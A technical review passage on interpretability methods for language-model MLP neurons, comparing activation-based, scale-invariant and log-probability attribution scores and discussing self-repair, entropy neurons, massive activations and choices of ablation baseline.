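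Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how much unit rankings can diverge in small image classifiers with ReLU. One method ranked units by the variance of their activation, and the other by that variance times the squared length of the unit's outgoing weights. Each method kept the top half of 256 units. Asiaee then rescaled every unit by its own random factor between 0.01 and 100, which changed the outputs by less than 0.00001, and ranked the units again. With variance alone, 34.6% of the units kept at least once were kept both times, compared with 33.3% for random choices. The second method kept exactly the same units both times.

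With the original scales, however, the two methods performed almost equally well. In one test, Asiaee kept three quarters of the units and swapped in activations from other images. The reduced network gave the same answer as the full one in 85.8% of cases when the ranking included the outgoing weights and in 85.0% when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training had apparently left the units in these networks at reasonable scales, and the fault in the variance ranking became serious only when someone rescaled them.

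The slope of the output with respect to the activation, g · v, is as arbitrary as the activation, because rescaling divides it by c. In a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters, Kim rescaled the up-projections and value vectors of the MLP neurons and ranked the neurons by the raw gradients of their weights before and after. The median overlap between the top-ranked sets was 0.352, even though the model's predictions did not change. Rescaling does not change the product m (g · v), because the factors of c cancel, or the effect of zero ablation.

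### What the length of the sub-update repairs

Rescaling does not change the length |m| · ‖v‖, so two researchers with functionally identical models will get the same ranking. The length is also the neuron-specific part of the upper limit, L × |m| × ‖v‖. If the largest L for any neuron in a layer is used for all of them, every sub-update shorter than ε/L has an effect smaller than ε. A single length threshold therefore works across the layer, whereas an activation threshold would have to be different for each neuron.

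Sub-update length is also a good criterion for the narrower purpose of reproducing a layer's output vector with fewer neurons. If the value vectors were all at right angles, the squared error from leaving out a set of neurons would be the sum of their squared sub-update lengths, so dropping the neurons with the shortest sub-updates would minimize the error for a given number dropped. Work on sparse activation has moved toward this criterion. *WINA* (2025) observes that earlier methods, including TEAL and CATS, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and ignore the weights that will multiply them. It instead multiplies each absolute value by the length of the matching weight column.

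A similar method, *WiSparse* (2026), gives an example from one attention block of Llama-3.1-8B, where channel 2244 of the output matrix has a small activation but one of the longest weight columns in the matrix. That channel is not an MLP neuron, but the arithmetic is the same. For this model's MLP neurons, however, when Ye and colleagues kept ten neurons per layer, choosing them by activation explained the same share of the layer's output as choosing them by activation times length. Value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B may not vary enough in length to change which neurons rank highest.

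The length of a sub-update does not account for its direction. A long sub-update can point almost anywhere, and only the part that lies along g changes the output. Kim warns that a score can be independent of scale without selecting useful components. Neurons A and B illustrate this, since their sub-updates have lengths of 2 and 0.6 under every rescaling.

### When a positive score lowers a token's probability

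The direction that matters depends on the output measure. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) object to the rule that a sub-update raises the probability of token w whenever its score for w, m (e_w · v), is positive. Geva and colleagues call the normalizing factor Z a constant, but Z changes when a neuron adds to the residual stream.

Yu and Ananiadou show the consequence with a vocabulary of four tokens. The stream gives the tokens scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. They then add vectors with various scores:

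| Scores added | Resulting probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.93 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |

In the second row, all four scores are positive, but three of the four tokens lose probability. Each score in the third row is 3 higher, yet the resulting distribution is the same, so larger scores don't necessarily mean a larger effect. Doubling the activation would double the scores in the second row and raise the first token's probability to 0.64. Reversing the sign as well would lower that probability to almost zero and leave the other tokens near their original probabilities.

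The exact rule follows from dividing the new probability by the old one. Write s_t for the score that the sub-update gives to token t. Then

p(w | x + m v) / p(w | x) = exp(s_w) / Σ_t p(t | x) exp(s_t)

The probability of w rises only if exp(s_w) exceeds the average of exp(s_t) over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. For small scores, the change in the log probability of w is about s_w minus the weighted average score. If one decodes the stream directly, without normalization, the gradient g for log p(w) is therefore e_w minus the weighted average of all tokens' unembedding vectors. A neuron that raises the scores of all plausible candidates equally has large positive scores and a long sub-update, but the sub-update is at a right angle to this gradient.

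The objection is more justified against the rule about signs than against the formula behind it. Yu and Ananiadou quote the formula without the factor for what the stream already contained. With that factor, as in its original form, the formula correctly gives the relative weights of different tokens after a sub-update. The rule about signs is roughly right when the weighted average score is close to zero, but it fails for neurons that raise or lower the scores of many likely tokens together.

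### Eight scores and ten ablated neurons

Yu and Ananiadou also ran an experiment missing from the two key-value papers. They ranked neurons by several scores, zeroed the top ones and ran the model again. They used GPT2-large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 MLP neurons, and Llama-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008. The prompts came from TriviaQA, and the answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Yu and Ananiadou kept only sentences where the model ranked the correct token among its top ten predictions and above other words of its type, which left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

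For each sentence, every score selected ten MLP neurons out of the whole model, which has 184,320 in the case of GPT2-large and 352,256 in the case of Llama-7B. The eight scores were:

- the activation |m|;
- the length of the value vector, ‖v‖;
- their product, |m| · ‖v‖;
- the inverse rank, 1/rank(w), where rank(w) is the position of the correct token when one multiplies v by the unembedding matrix and sorts the vocabulary;
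- the activation times the inverse rank;
- the log probability of w when one decodes the sub-update on its own;
- the probability increase, which is the rise in the probability of w when one adds the sub-update to the stream that enters the MLP layer and decodes the result;
- the log probability increase, the same difference in log probabilities, which is the score Yu and Ananiadou propose.

They then set the ten neurons' parameters to zero, which zero-ablates them at every token position, and measured the total effect on the correct token. The table gives the correct token's mean reciprocal rank (MRR, the average of 1/rank, where 1 is perfect), mean probability in percent and mean log probability.

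| Neurons chosen by | GPT2-large MRR | Prob. | Log prob. | Llama-7B MRR | Prob. | Log prob. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ablation | 0.361 | 7.1 | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5 | −2.24 |
| Activation | 0.439 | 8.6 | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9 | −2.35 |
| Value vector length | 0.363 | 7.1 | −3.14 | 0.549 | 21.3 | −2.25 |
| Activation × length | 0.394 | 8.1 | −3.06 | 0.523 | 22.6 | −2.39 |
| Inverse rank | 0.306 | 5.8 | −3.40 | 0.493 | 18.1 | −2.49 |
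| Activation × inverse rank | 0.232 | 4.0 | −3.80 | 0.389 | 13.0 | −3.06 |
| Log probability | 0.214 | 3.6 | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8 | −3.35 |
| Probability increase | 0.219 | 3.7 | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0 | −3.57 |
| Log probability increase | 0.201 | 3.4 | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2 | −3.91 |

Zeroing the ten most active neurons made the correct answer more likely on average in both GPT2-large and Llama-7B, and zeroing the ten with the longest sub-updates had nearly the same effect. Both rankings missed neurons that support the correct answer. Zeroing the ten neurons with the highest log probability increase cut the answer's probability from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B.

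Activation adds some information once the direction is known. Choosing neurons by inverse rank alone lowered the probability by 18% of its original value in GPT2-large and 16% in Llama-7B. Multiplying the inverse rank by the activation increased the reductions to 44% and 40%. This increase would be expected if activation is one factor in a product.

Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the length of the value vector is unimportant for attribution, but their results don't support so strong a claim. Ranking by ‖v‖ alone was bound to fail because it selects the same ten neurons for every sentence, whether or not they are active. The best score in the table also depends on the length, because it adds the complete sub-update to the residual stream before decoding.

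The choice between probability and log probability also affected which neurons ranked highest. In Llama-7B, ranking by probability increase selected neurons in layers 23 to 31, while ranking by log probability increase also selected some from layer 17 upwards. To find out why, Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps along a straight line from the first layer's input to the final residual stream, decoding the vector at each step. The log probability of the correct token rose almost steadily over the first 40 steps, and the probability rose steadily over the last 20. A sub-update in an earlier layer can raise a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is a large change in log probability but almost none in probability. In the first-order formula, the two measures have different gradients at the same point in the stream.

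### Influence in the wrong direction, and neurons lower down the list

The experiment is strong evidence against ranking neurons by activation to find those that support a correct answer, but weaker evidence that highly active neurons have no influence. A score did well only if zeroing the neurons it ranked highest lowered the correct token's probability, so a neuron that works against that token counted as a failure. In GPT2-large, zeroing the ten most active neurons raised the probability from 7.1% to 8.6% and improved the token's average rank. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that strongly active neurons may favour competing tokens. If so, these neurons do have a causal effect, but it lowers the correct token's probability.

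Averaging seems to hide some of the effect in the Llama-7B figures. Removing the ten most active neurons raised the mean probability of the correct token but lowered its mean log probability, which can happen only if the probability rose on some sentences and fell on others. Averaging the absolute change on each sentence, as Stolfo and colleagues do, would have better measured how influential the most active neurons are.

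The sample is also narrow. Yu and Ananiadou list among their limitations that they studied only six types of knowledge and two models, and that they did not compare with gradient and causal mediation methods. The models, GPT2-large and Llama-7B, date from 2019 and early 2023. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) gives some indication that the problem persists in larger models. It compares ways of choosing neurons to mask in three 70-billion-parameter models by measuring how much perplexity rises. Ranking by activation was moderately effective, but the paper reports that both this ranking and ranking by gradient size missed the neurons whose removal does the most damage. Each ranking uses only one factor of m (g · v).

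The experiments don't show whether the neurons at the bottom of any of these rankings are negligible, because they removed only neurons from the top. Yu and Ananiadou provide a partial control in a further test, where they zeroed 100 MLP neurons and 200 units in the attention blocks, all chosen by log probability increase. The correct token lost over 99% of its probability in both models. Zeroing the same number at random lowered the probability and the MRR by less than 0.3%. Most neurons in a random sample are presumably not among the most active, so a few hundred ordinary neurons seem to matter very little for these answers, though 300 is a tiny fraction of the total.

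Their own scores also give a reason for caution about removing larger numbers of neurons. For answers that are languages, the log probability increases of all the MLP neurons in Llama-7B add up to 2.5. The positive scores add up to 77.4, so the negative ones add up to about −75. The top 100 neurons account for only 6.4, so roughly nine tenths of the positive total comes from other neurons, whose individual contributions are small and mostly canceled by negative ones. The other five types of answer show the same pattern. Removing more of one sign than the other could change the output a good deal.

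Averaged over a dataset, the effect of ablating a single neuron is usually too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons in a gated model with 250,880 of them and recorded the loss on the tokens of the model's step-by-step reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, smaller than the 0.0001 produced by a sham change about the size of a rounding error. Rankings of single neurons by effect, calculated separately on two halves of the data, had a correlation of 0.059, which is close to chance. These results support the claim that weakly active neurons are harmless to remove one at a time, but they don't show that activation predicts this, since the same appears to hold for most neurons whatever their activation. They also don't rule out neurons that matter a great deal on a few inputs and hardly at all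 on the rest.

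## How later layers enlarge, redirect or cancel a neuron's effect

A sub-update's length and direction can be computed as soon as the MLP layer has run, but its total effect depends on how the rest of the model processes it. The final normalization can turn a vector that favours no token into a sizeable change in the probabilities. Later neurons can amplify a small sub-update or cancel a large one. The model also depends on a few extreme values that are nearly the same for every text.

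### Entropy neurons and the final normalization

Stolfo and colleagues studied a small group of neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small that appear to have almost no effect on the output. Multiplying their value vectors by the unembedding matrix gives nearly the same score to every token, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Yet these value vectors are unusually long, and weight decay would probably have shrunk them unless they lowered the loss in some other way. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier called them entropy neurons because changing their activations changes the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the tokens.

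In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition of this matrix splits the stream into 768 orthogonal directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly a vector in that direction changes the logits. The singular values drop to almost zero from about the 755th direction onwards, so a vector in the last dozen or so directions barely changes any token's logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

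Such a vector still makes the residual stream longer. The logit of token t is (r · u_t) / s, where r is the final stream and the divisor s grows with its length. An entropy neuron leaves r · u_t almost unchanged for every t but raises s, so all the logits shrink by about the same factor. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and entropy neurons add a vector of length 7.5 at a right angle to it. The new length is 12.5, and every logit falls by a fifth. With three tokens, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 3.2, 1.6 and 0. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls from 0.87 to 0.80.

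To test this, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons, one at a time, on 25,600 tokens of web text. They compared each neuron's total effect on the loss with its direct effect, which they measured with the normalization scale held fixed. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Normalization accounted for the largest share of the effect in the neurons that wrote most heavily in the near-zero directions.

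LLaMA2 7B has similar neurons. Ablating them on 4,000 tokens changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token, so their effect appears in the loss but hardly at all in the number of changed predictions. The researchers report broadly consistent results for GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

The length of an entropy neuron's sub-update is a better guide to its influence than the direction. The neuron appears nearly irrelevant if its sub-update is decoded into token scores without accounting for the normalization. Activation alone is also a poor guide because it leaves out the unusual length of the neuron's value vector.

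Ordinary components change the divisor too, usually in a way that hides part of their own effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked this out for attention heads in the last layer. If S is the normalization scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a component that points roughly the same way as the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so S/S′ is above 1 and the remaining logits grow. Suppose the token's logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.3, and removing the rescaled direct effect subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

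For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, the change in scale offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because the fractions vary so much.

The same formula applies to an MLP neuron in the last layer. For a short sub-update, S/S′ − 1 is approximately m (r · v) / ‖r‖². Both this quantity and the direct effect are proportional to the activation, so normalization can cancel as large a share of a weakly active neuron's effect as of a strongly active one's.

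### Query neurons and relays

Neurons in earlier layers can influence an answer without writing anything that resembles it. Yu and Ananiadou distinguish value neurons, whose sub-updates raise the correct token's probability directly, from query neurons, which help activate the value neurons. They found the important value neurons only in deep layers.

Their score for query neurons follows from the sum in the residual stream. The stream that a later neuron i reads through its key vector k_i contains the sub-update of every earlier neuron j at that position. Normalization aside, neuron j contributes

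m_j (k_i · v_j)

to the input of neuron i. Activation is again one factor in a product, but the direction that matters is now the key vector of a later neuron instead of a token's unembedding vector. A neuron whose value vector is at a right angle to every token's vector can score highly.

A later neuron can enlarge an early neuron's effect. Suppose an early ReLU neuron has an activation of 0.2, and the dot product of its value vector with a later neuron's key is 2. The early neuron adds 0.4 to the later neuron's input, raising it from −0.1 to 0.3 and turning the later neuron on. If each unit of the later neuron's activation adds 3 to a token's logit, the early neuron has raised that logit by 0.9. Its direct effect might be only 0.02. The early neuron may also feed many later neurons, some of which may lower the same logit.

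In both models that Yu and Ananiadou studied, the chain usually has three steps. MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers activate units in the attention blocks of middle and deep layers, which then activate the MLP value neurons. They report that intervening on 1,000 query neurons (about 0.3% of the MLP neurons in Llama-7B) can change the final prediction significantly. This shows that these neurons matter as a group, but not how much each one matters. The score is approximate because it assumes that the activation function keeps the contributions in the same order. The published formula also gives each neuron one key vector, while a gated neuron, as in Llama-7B, has two input vectors.

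A single neuron in the middle of a model can have a large effect on its output. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each statement, they measured a margin, which was the logits of the "true" tokens minus those of the "false" tokens, with the sign reversed for false statements. They then added the margins for the two kinds of statement. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct the total was 7.78. When they gave one neuron in layer 18 the activation it had on the partner statement, the total fell by 53%, to 3.67. In each of the other three models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, a pair of neurons accounted for 54% to 57% of the total.

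The Llama neuron's value vector promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so some of the neuron's effect is direct. Ahmad and colleagues also examined later components in the four models and found that 16 reinforced the signal from these core neurons, while many more opposed it.

### Self-repair after an ablation

McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect on the top token's logit was larger than the effect of ablating the layer. One would expect the ablation effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers.

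Ablating an attention layer did less damage than expected for two main reasons. First, a later attention layer often raised the token's logit more than it had before the ablation, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Second, late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token, lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout cannot explain these responses, because this model was trained without it. Dropout disables random parts of a model during training, which could teach the model to cope with missing parts.

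Rushing and Nanda found the same phenomenon, which they call self-repair, when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair on average over a million tokens of training text, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation of a head that had supported the correct token. Some heads showed no clear relation between direct effect and ablation effect.

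MLP neurons did some of the repair. The neuron that repaired most typically had a negative direct effect on the correct token before the ablation and a smaller negative effect afterwards. It had been cancelling part of the head's contribution, and it cancelled less once the head was ablated. In Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron in the last layer offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The strongest repairing neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

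Nobody has established why models self-repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream may carry a preliminary prediction, and that many components each reduce whatever error remains in it. If an ablation leaves more error, later components would then correct more. They call the idea speculative and point out that some kinds of attention head don't seem to undergo self-repair.

### What an ablation measures when other components compensate

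A small ablation effect can arise in two ways. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with toy models of erasure, where a later component cancels an earlier one, and self-repair, where a later component steps in only when the earlier one fails. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on a token's logit is 1, but ablating the neuron lowers the logit by only 0.3:

| | Erasure | Backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
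| Neuron's direct effect | 1 | 1 |
| Later component's effect, intact model | −0.7 | 0 |
| Later component's effect, neuron ablated | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sum, intact model | 0.3 | 1 |
| Sum, neuron ablated | 0 | 0.7 |
| Change caused by the ablation | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In the erasure column, 0.3 is a fair measure of the neuron's contribution, because its activity also caused later layers to subtract 0.7. In the backup column, the neuron supplied the entire logit, and the ablation understates its ordinary contribution because another component compensated when the neuron was removed. The ablation result alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

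Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like backup is opposition that was there all along. The 0 in the backup column could be the sum of 0.7 that the later component gets from other inputs and −0.7 that it gets from the neuron. Removing the neuron would then reveal the 0.7 without switching anything on. To find out, they changed the signal of the core neurons in steps instead of deleting it. They called the size of the signal the dose, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. If the opposition is constant, a later component's contribution to the correct verdict should follow a straight line:

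contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't vary with the dose λ, and γ is the slope. In the example, own is 0.7 and γ is −0.7, so the contribution is 0 at λ = 1, 0.35 at λ = 0.5 and 0.7 at λ = 0. A backup component that switches on only after a failure would instead stay near 0 as λ falls, then jump.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to three doses and used them to predict two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 later components, which included MLP neurons and parts of attention heads, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they opposed the core neurons, and the other 16 reinforced them. In Gemma-2-9B-it, one neuron in layer 38 contributed −2.1 to the verdict in the intact model. Its contribution rose to +3.9 as the dose fell far enough to reverse the core signal.

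The size of the slope was also partly predictable from the weights. The slope tended to be larger when the core neuron's value vector more closely matched the weights that the later component uses to read the residual stream, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases checked. That is far less than in the attention-head experiments, although the two studies measured different quantities on different text.

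If this pattern is general, an ablation that stays within a neuron's natural range estimates its net effect roughly correctly, even when its direct effect is much larger. But the evidence comes from one true-or-false task and one answer position. The researchers selected the later components because their weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the 52 to 16 split is weak evidence about components in general. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit, and the response levels off beyond λ = −1. A zero ablation can fall well outside the range where the lines fit.

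Ablation is therefore the right way to test whether the model can do without a neuron, but it is less reliable evidence of what the neuron did in the original run. A strongly active neuron may supply most of a token's logit and still have a small ablation effect, so the activation proxy will seem to have failed if ablation is used to judge it. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant, and think important components may be more likely to withstand ablation.

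Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit research, where researchers only have to decide whether a component belongs to the circuit. Components differ so much in importance that losing a fraction of the measured effect rarely changes that decision outside borderline cases. Reporting the direct effect next to the total effect would show where the two differ. They also recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalization scale fixed during an ablation.

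It is still unclear how much self-repair follows the ablation of a typical MLP neuron. The earlier experiments ablated whole layers or attention heads, and the core neurons in the true-or-false task are exceptional. Most neurons have very little effect on average when ablated individually, but this could be because they contribute little in the first place rather than because of self-repair.

### Massive activations

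A few coordinates of a language model's residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call them massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They use "activation" for one coordinate at one token position, whereas a neuron's activation is the number m that multiplies its value vector. The two are related because a coordinate can become that large only if some block writes a very large vector. *House of Cards* (2024), which mainly examines Llama-3-8B, traces massive activations to the intermediate state of an MLP layer, where the neuron activations are.

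LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations on a typical input. The largest averages about 2,560, while the median size of a coordinate is 0.2. They always occur in the same two of the stream's coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and remain almost constant until layer 30. Sun and colleagues replaced them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks:

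| Model | Intervention | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of median-sized coordinates did no harm. On its own, this comparison suggests that size indicates importance. But the massive activations could be replaced with constants without harm, so the model depends on them being large, not on them varying with the text. Sun and colleagues describe them as biases, fixed terms that a layer adds whatever its input. In the layers after they appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them.

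Zeroing massive activations harms some models far more than others. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports perplexities from about 7 to more than 10^27 after the same kind of intervention.

### The search for critical neurons

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* looked for the smallest set of units that a model cannot do without. The method adds strong random noise to the embedded input 100 times and scores each unit by the average absolute change in its activation. It then zeroes units cumulatively, from the highest score down, until perplexity rises at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 units. Zeroing three units in Gemma-7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 6 × 10^21. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most resistant model, zeroing 45 units raised it from 7.4 to 101.

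Zeroing a single critical unit did little. Perplexity stayed near normal until almost the whole set had been zeroed, and then the model collapsed suddenly. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search found the same three units with 16 texts in five languages.

It is doubtful that these units are neurons as this report defines them. The paper counts over 1.1 billion of them in a 72-billion-parameter model, which has only a few million MLP neurons. It also places most of the critical ones in the matrix that holds the value vectors. If the researchers zeroed that matrix's outputs, they zeroed coordinates of the MLP output, not neurons. Some of the critical units could then be the coordinates that carry massive activations. This would fit their small number, their independence from the text and the severity of the collapse, but the paper doesn't establish it.

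In a further test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the researchers multiplied the activations of the seven critical units by different factors. Perplexity was 5.5 with the original activations, 6.1 when they were halved and 3.9 million when they were set to zero. Reversing their signs without changing their sizes raised it to only 26, so size evidently matters much more than sign. One possible reason is that a very large coordinate dominates the divisor in the next normalization. Reversing its sign leaves the divisor unchanged, while removing it shrinks the divisor and enlarges all the other coordinates.

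In the paper's comparison with activation ranking, zeroing up to 1,000 of the top-ranked units raised perplexity only modestly. This suggests that the critical units are not simply the most active ones. If all the critical units had been among those 1,000, the model should have collapsed, so at least some must have ranked lower, unless zeroing the other units somehow prevented the collapse.

However, the result depends on how the ranking averaged over tokens and treated negative values. A unit with an enormous value at the first token and small values elsewhere could have a modest average. A unit with a large negative value would come last if the ranking didn't use absolute values. The paper does not report how many critical units were among the most active, and that count would settle the question.

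### General damage and influence on an answer

With its critical units removed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "What is the capital of France?" with a string of slashes. It gave the same kind of output when asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Scores on all seven benchmarks fell to zero in the three large models tested. The units are as necessary for every other answer as they are for "Paris", so they don't explain why the model chose Paris over Rome. Perplexity on general text measures only this kind of general damage.

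An experimenter can measure a unit's influence on a particular answer by replacing its activation with the value it has on a comparable prompt with a different answer, then recording the change in the logit difference between the two answers. A massive activation has nearly the same value on both prompts, so swapping it changes almost nothing. In the true-or-false experiment, a similar swap of one Llama neuron's activation removed half the margin and left the rest of the computation intact.

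The distinction also affects lists of the most active neurons. A neuron that is extremely active at the first token of every text can top the list for every prompt, and its rank then provides no information about the answer to any of them.

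## Low compared with what: zero, the neuron's average and its usual range

The massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied look indispensable when replaced with zero but irrelevant when replaced with their average. The choice of reference also matters for ordinary neurons, though less. The activation proxy compares activations with zero, and comparing them with each neuron's own average instead can reverse the order of the neurons on a given input.

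### Where zero lies in a neuron's range

Zero is the lowest activation a ReLU neuron can have, but GELU and SiLU neurons can have negative activations. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 at an input near −0.75, and SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at an input near −1.28. For inputs far below zero, both functions are close to zero.

Because of GELU's dip, the activation doesn't show how close a neuron is to switching on. Inputs of −0.25 and −1.5 both give an activation of −0.10. If an earlier neuron adds 0.5 to each input, the first activation rises to 0.15 and the second falls to −0.16.

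Negative activations stay small in an ungated model because the activation function dips only slightly below zero, but they can be large in a gated model. With SiLU, for example, a gate input of 3 and an up-projection of −2 give an activation of −5.7.

Sorting by signed value puts neurons with large negative activations last. Suppose four neurons have activations of 2.0, 0.4, −0.01 and −5.7 and value vectors of equal length. The fourth adds by far the longest vector, but a signed ranking places it below the third, which adds almost nothing. A researcher who keeps only neurons with activations above 0.1 would keep the first two and discard the fourth.

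Signs also matter when a researcher averages over a dataset. A gated neuron with an activation of 3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half has an average of 0, although its activation is never near 0. Its average absolute activation is 3, which is a reasonable measure of how strongly the neuron usually responds but would be a poor replacement value in an ablation, since 3 is one of the neuron's two extremes.

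### A neuron that is usually active

A neuron might average 1.5 over ordinary text but have an activation of 0.1 on the current input. Zero ablation changes that activation by 0.1, and mean ablation changes it by 1.4. If each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a token's logit, zero ablation lowers the logit by 0.05 and mean ablation raises it by 0.7. The neuron hardly matters here when measured by zero ablation, but mean ablation shows that its low activation keeps the logit 0.7 lower than its average activation would, so the low value carries information about the text.

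The choice of reference can reverse a whole ranking. The three neurons below have the same value vector and differ only in their activations:

| Neuron | Average activation | Activation on this input | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Q | 1.5 | 1.6 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| R | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Zero ablation ranks the neurons in the order Q, R, P, and mean ablation reverses that order. The two methods agree only for neuron R, whose average activation is zero.

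To see what separates them, write μ for the neuron's average and split its sub-update in two:

m v = μ v + (m − μ) v

The first part is the same on every input. Across all the neurons in a layer, these first parts add up to a fixed vector. One could store that vector as a bias term and subtract each neuron's μ from its activation without changing anything the model computes. Mean ablation removes only the part that varies with the text, while zero ablation removes both parts.

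The right reference depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to skip a neuron's computation without replacing its output needs to know the effect of setting the activation to zero. If the question is why the model gave a particular answer on a particular text, the relevant quantity is usually the activation's difference from its average. The argument that removing a weak enough activation must have little effect holds only for the first purpose, because the upper limit on the effect is proportional to how far the ablation moves the activation. Zero ablation moves it by |m|, but mean ablation moves it by |m − μ|, which can be large even when m is tiny.

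Averaged over many inputs, the distances follow a simple rule. Let σ be the standard deviation of the neuron's activation, a measure of how far it typically strays from μ. The average squared change in the activation is then

- σ² + μ² for zero ablation,
- σ² for mean ablation,
- 2σ² for resample ablation, if the replacement comes from an unrelated input of the same kind.

For a neuron with mean activation μ = 1.5 and standard deviation σ = 0.5, the expected squared change in activation is 2.5 under zero ablation, 0.25 under mean ablation and 0.5 under resampling. If μ is 0, zero and mean ablation are the same operation, and resampling produces twice their expected squared change. A component can therefore look more important under resampling because resampling disturbs it more.

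Dividing an activation's distance from the average by the standard deviation σ compares it with the neuron's usual range. An activation of 0.1 is 2.8 standard deviations below an average of 1.5 if σ is 0.5, which is unusual, but less than half a standard deviation below it if σ is 3. This score does not change when someone rescales the neuron. However, a neuron whose activation hardly varies can get a very high score from a shift of 0.001. A high score shows that something about the input is unusual for that neuron, but the length of the change in the residual stream is still |m − μ| · ‖v‖.

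### Testing the replacement values

A neuron's average activation isn't always typical. A neuron that is at 0 on 90% of tokens and at 10 on the rest averages 1, an activation it never has. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama propose peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value instead of its average. They sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin, which is near 0 for the neuron in the example.

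They reason that a neuron stays at a default value, often zero, unless the input contains something it responds to. Ablating the neuron by fixing it at any constant removes what it had computed about the input. Ablation may also push the residual stream into a state the model doesn't normally encounter, and this harm is greater when the constant is far from the default.

To compare replacement values, they ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% until none were left. The models included two text generators, OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, which they tested on 100,000 tokens. With all neurons intact, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of them ablated, accuracy depended on the replacement:

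| Replacement in half the neurons | Mistral 7B accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Most common value | 51.3% |
| Average | 49.7% |
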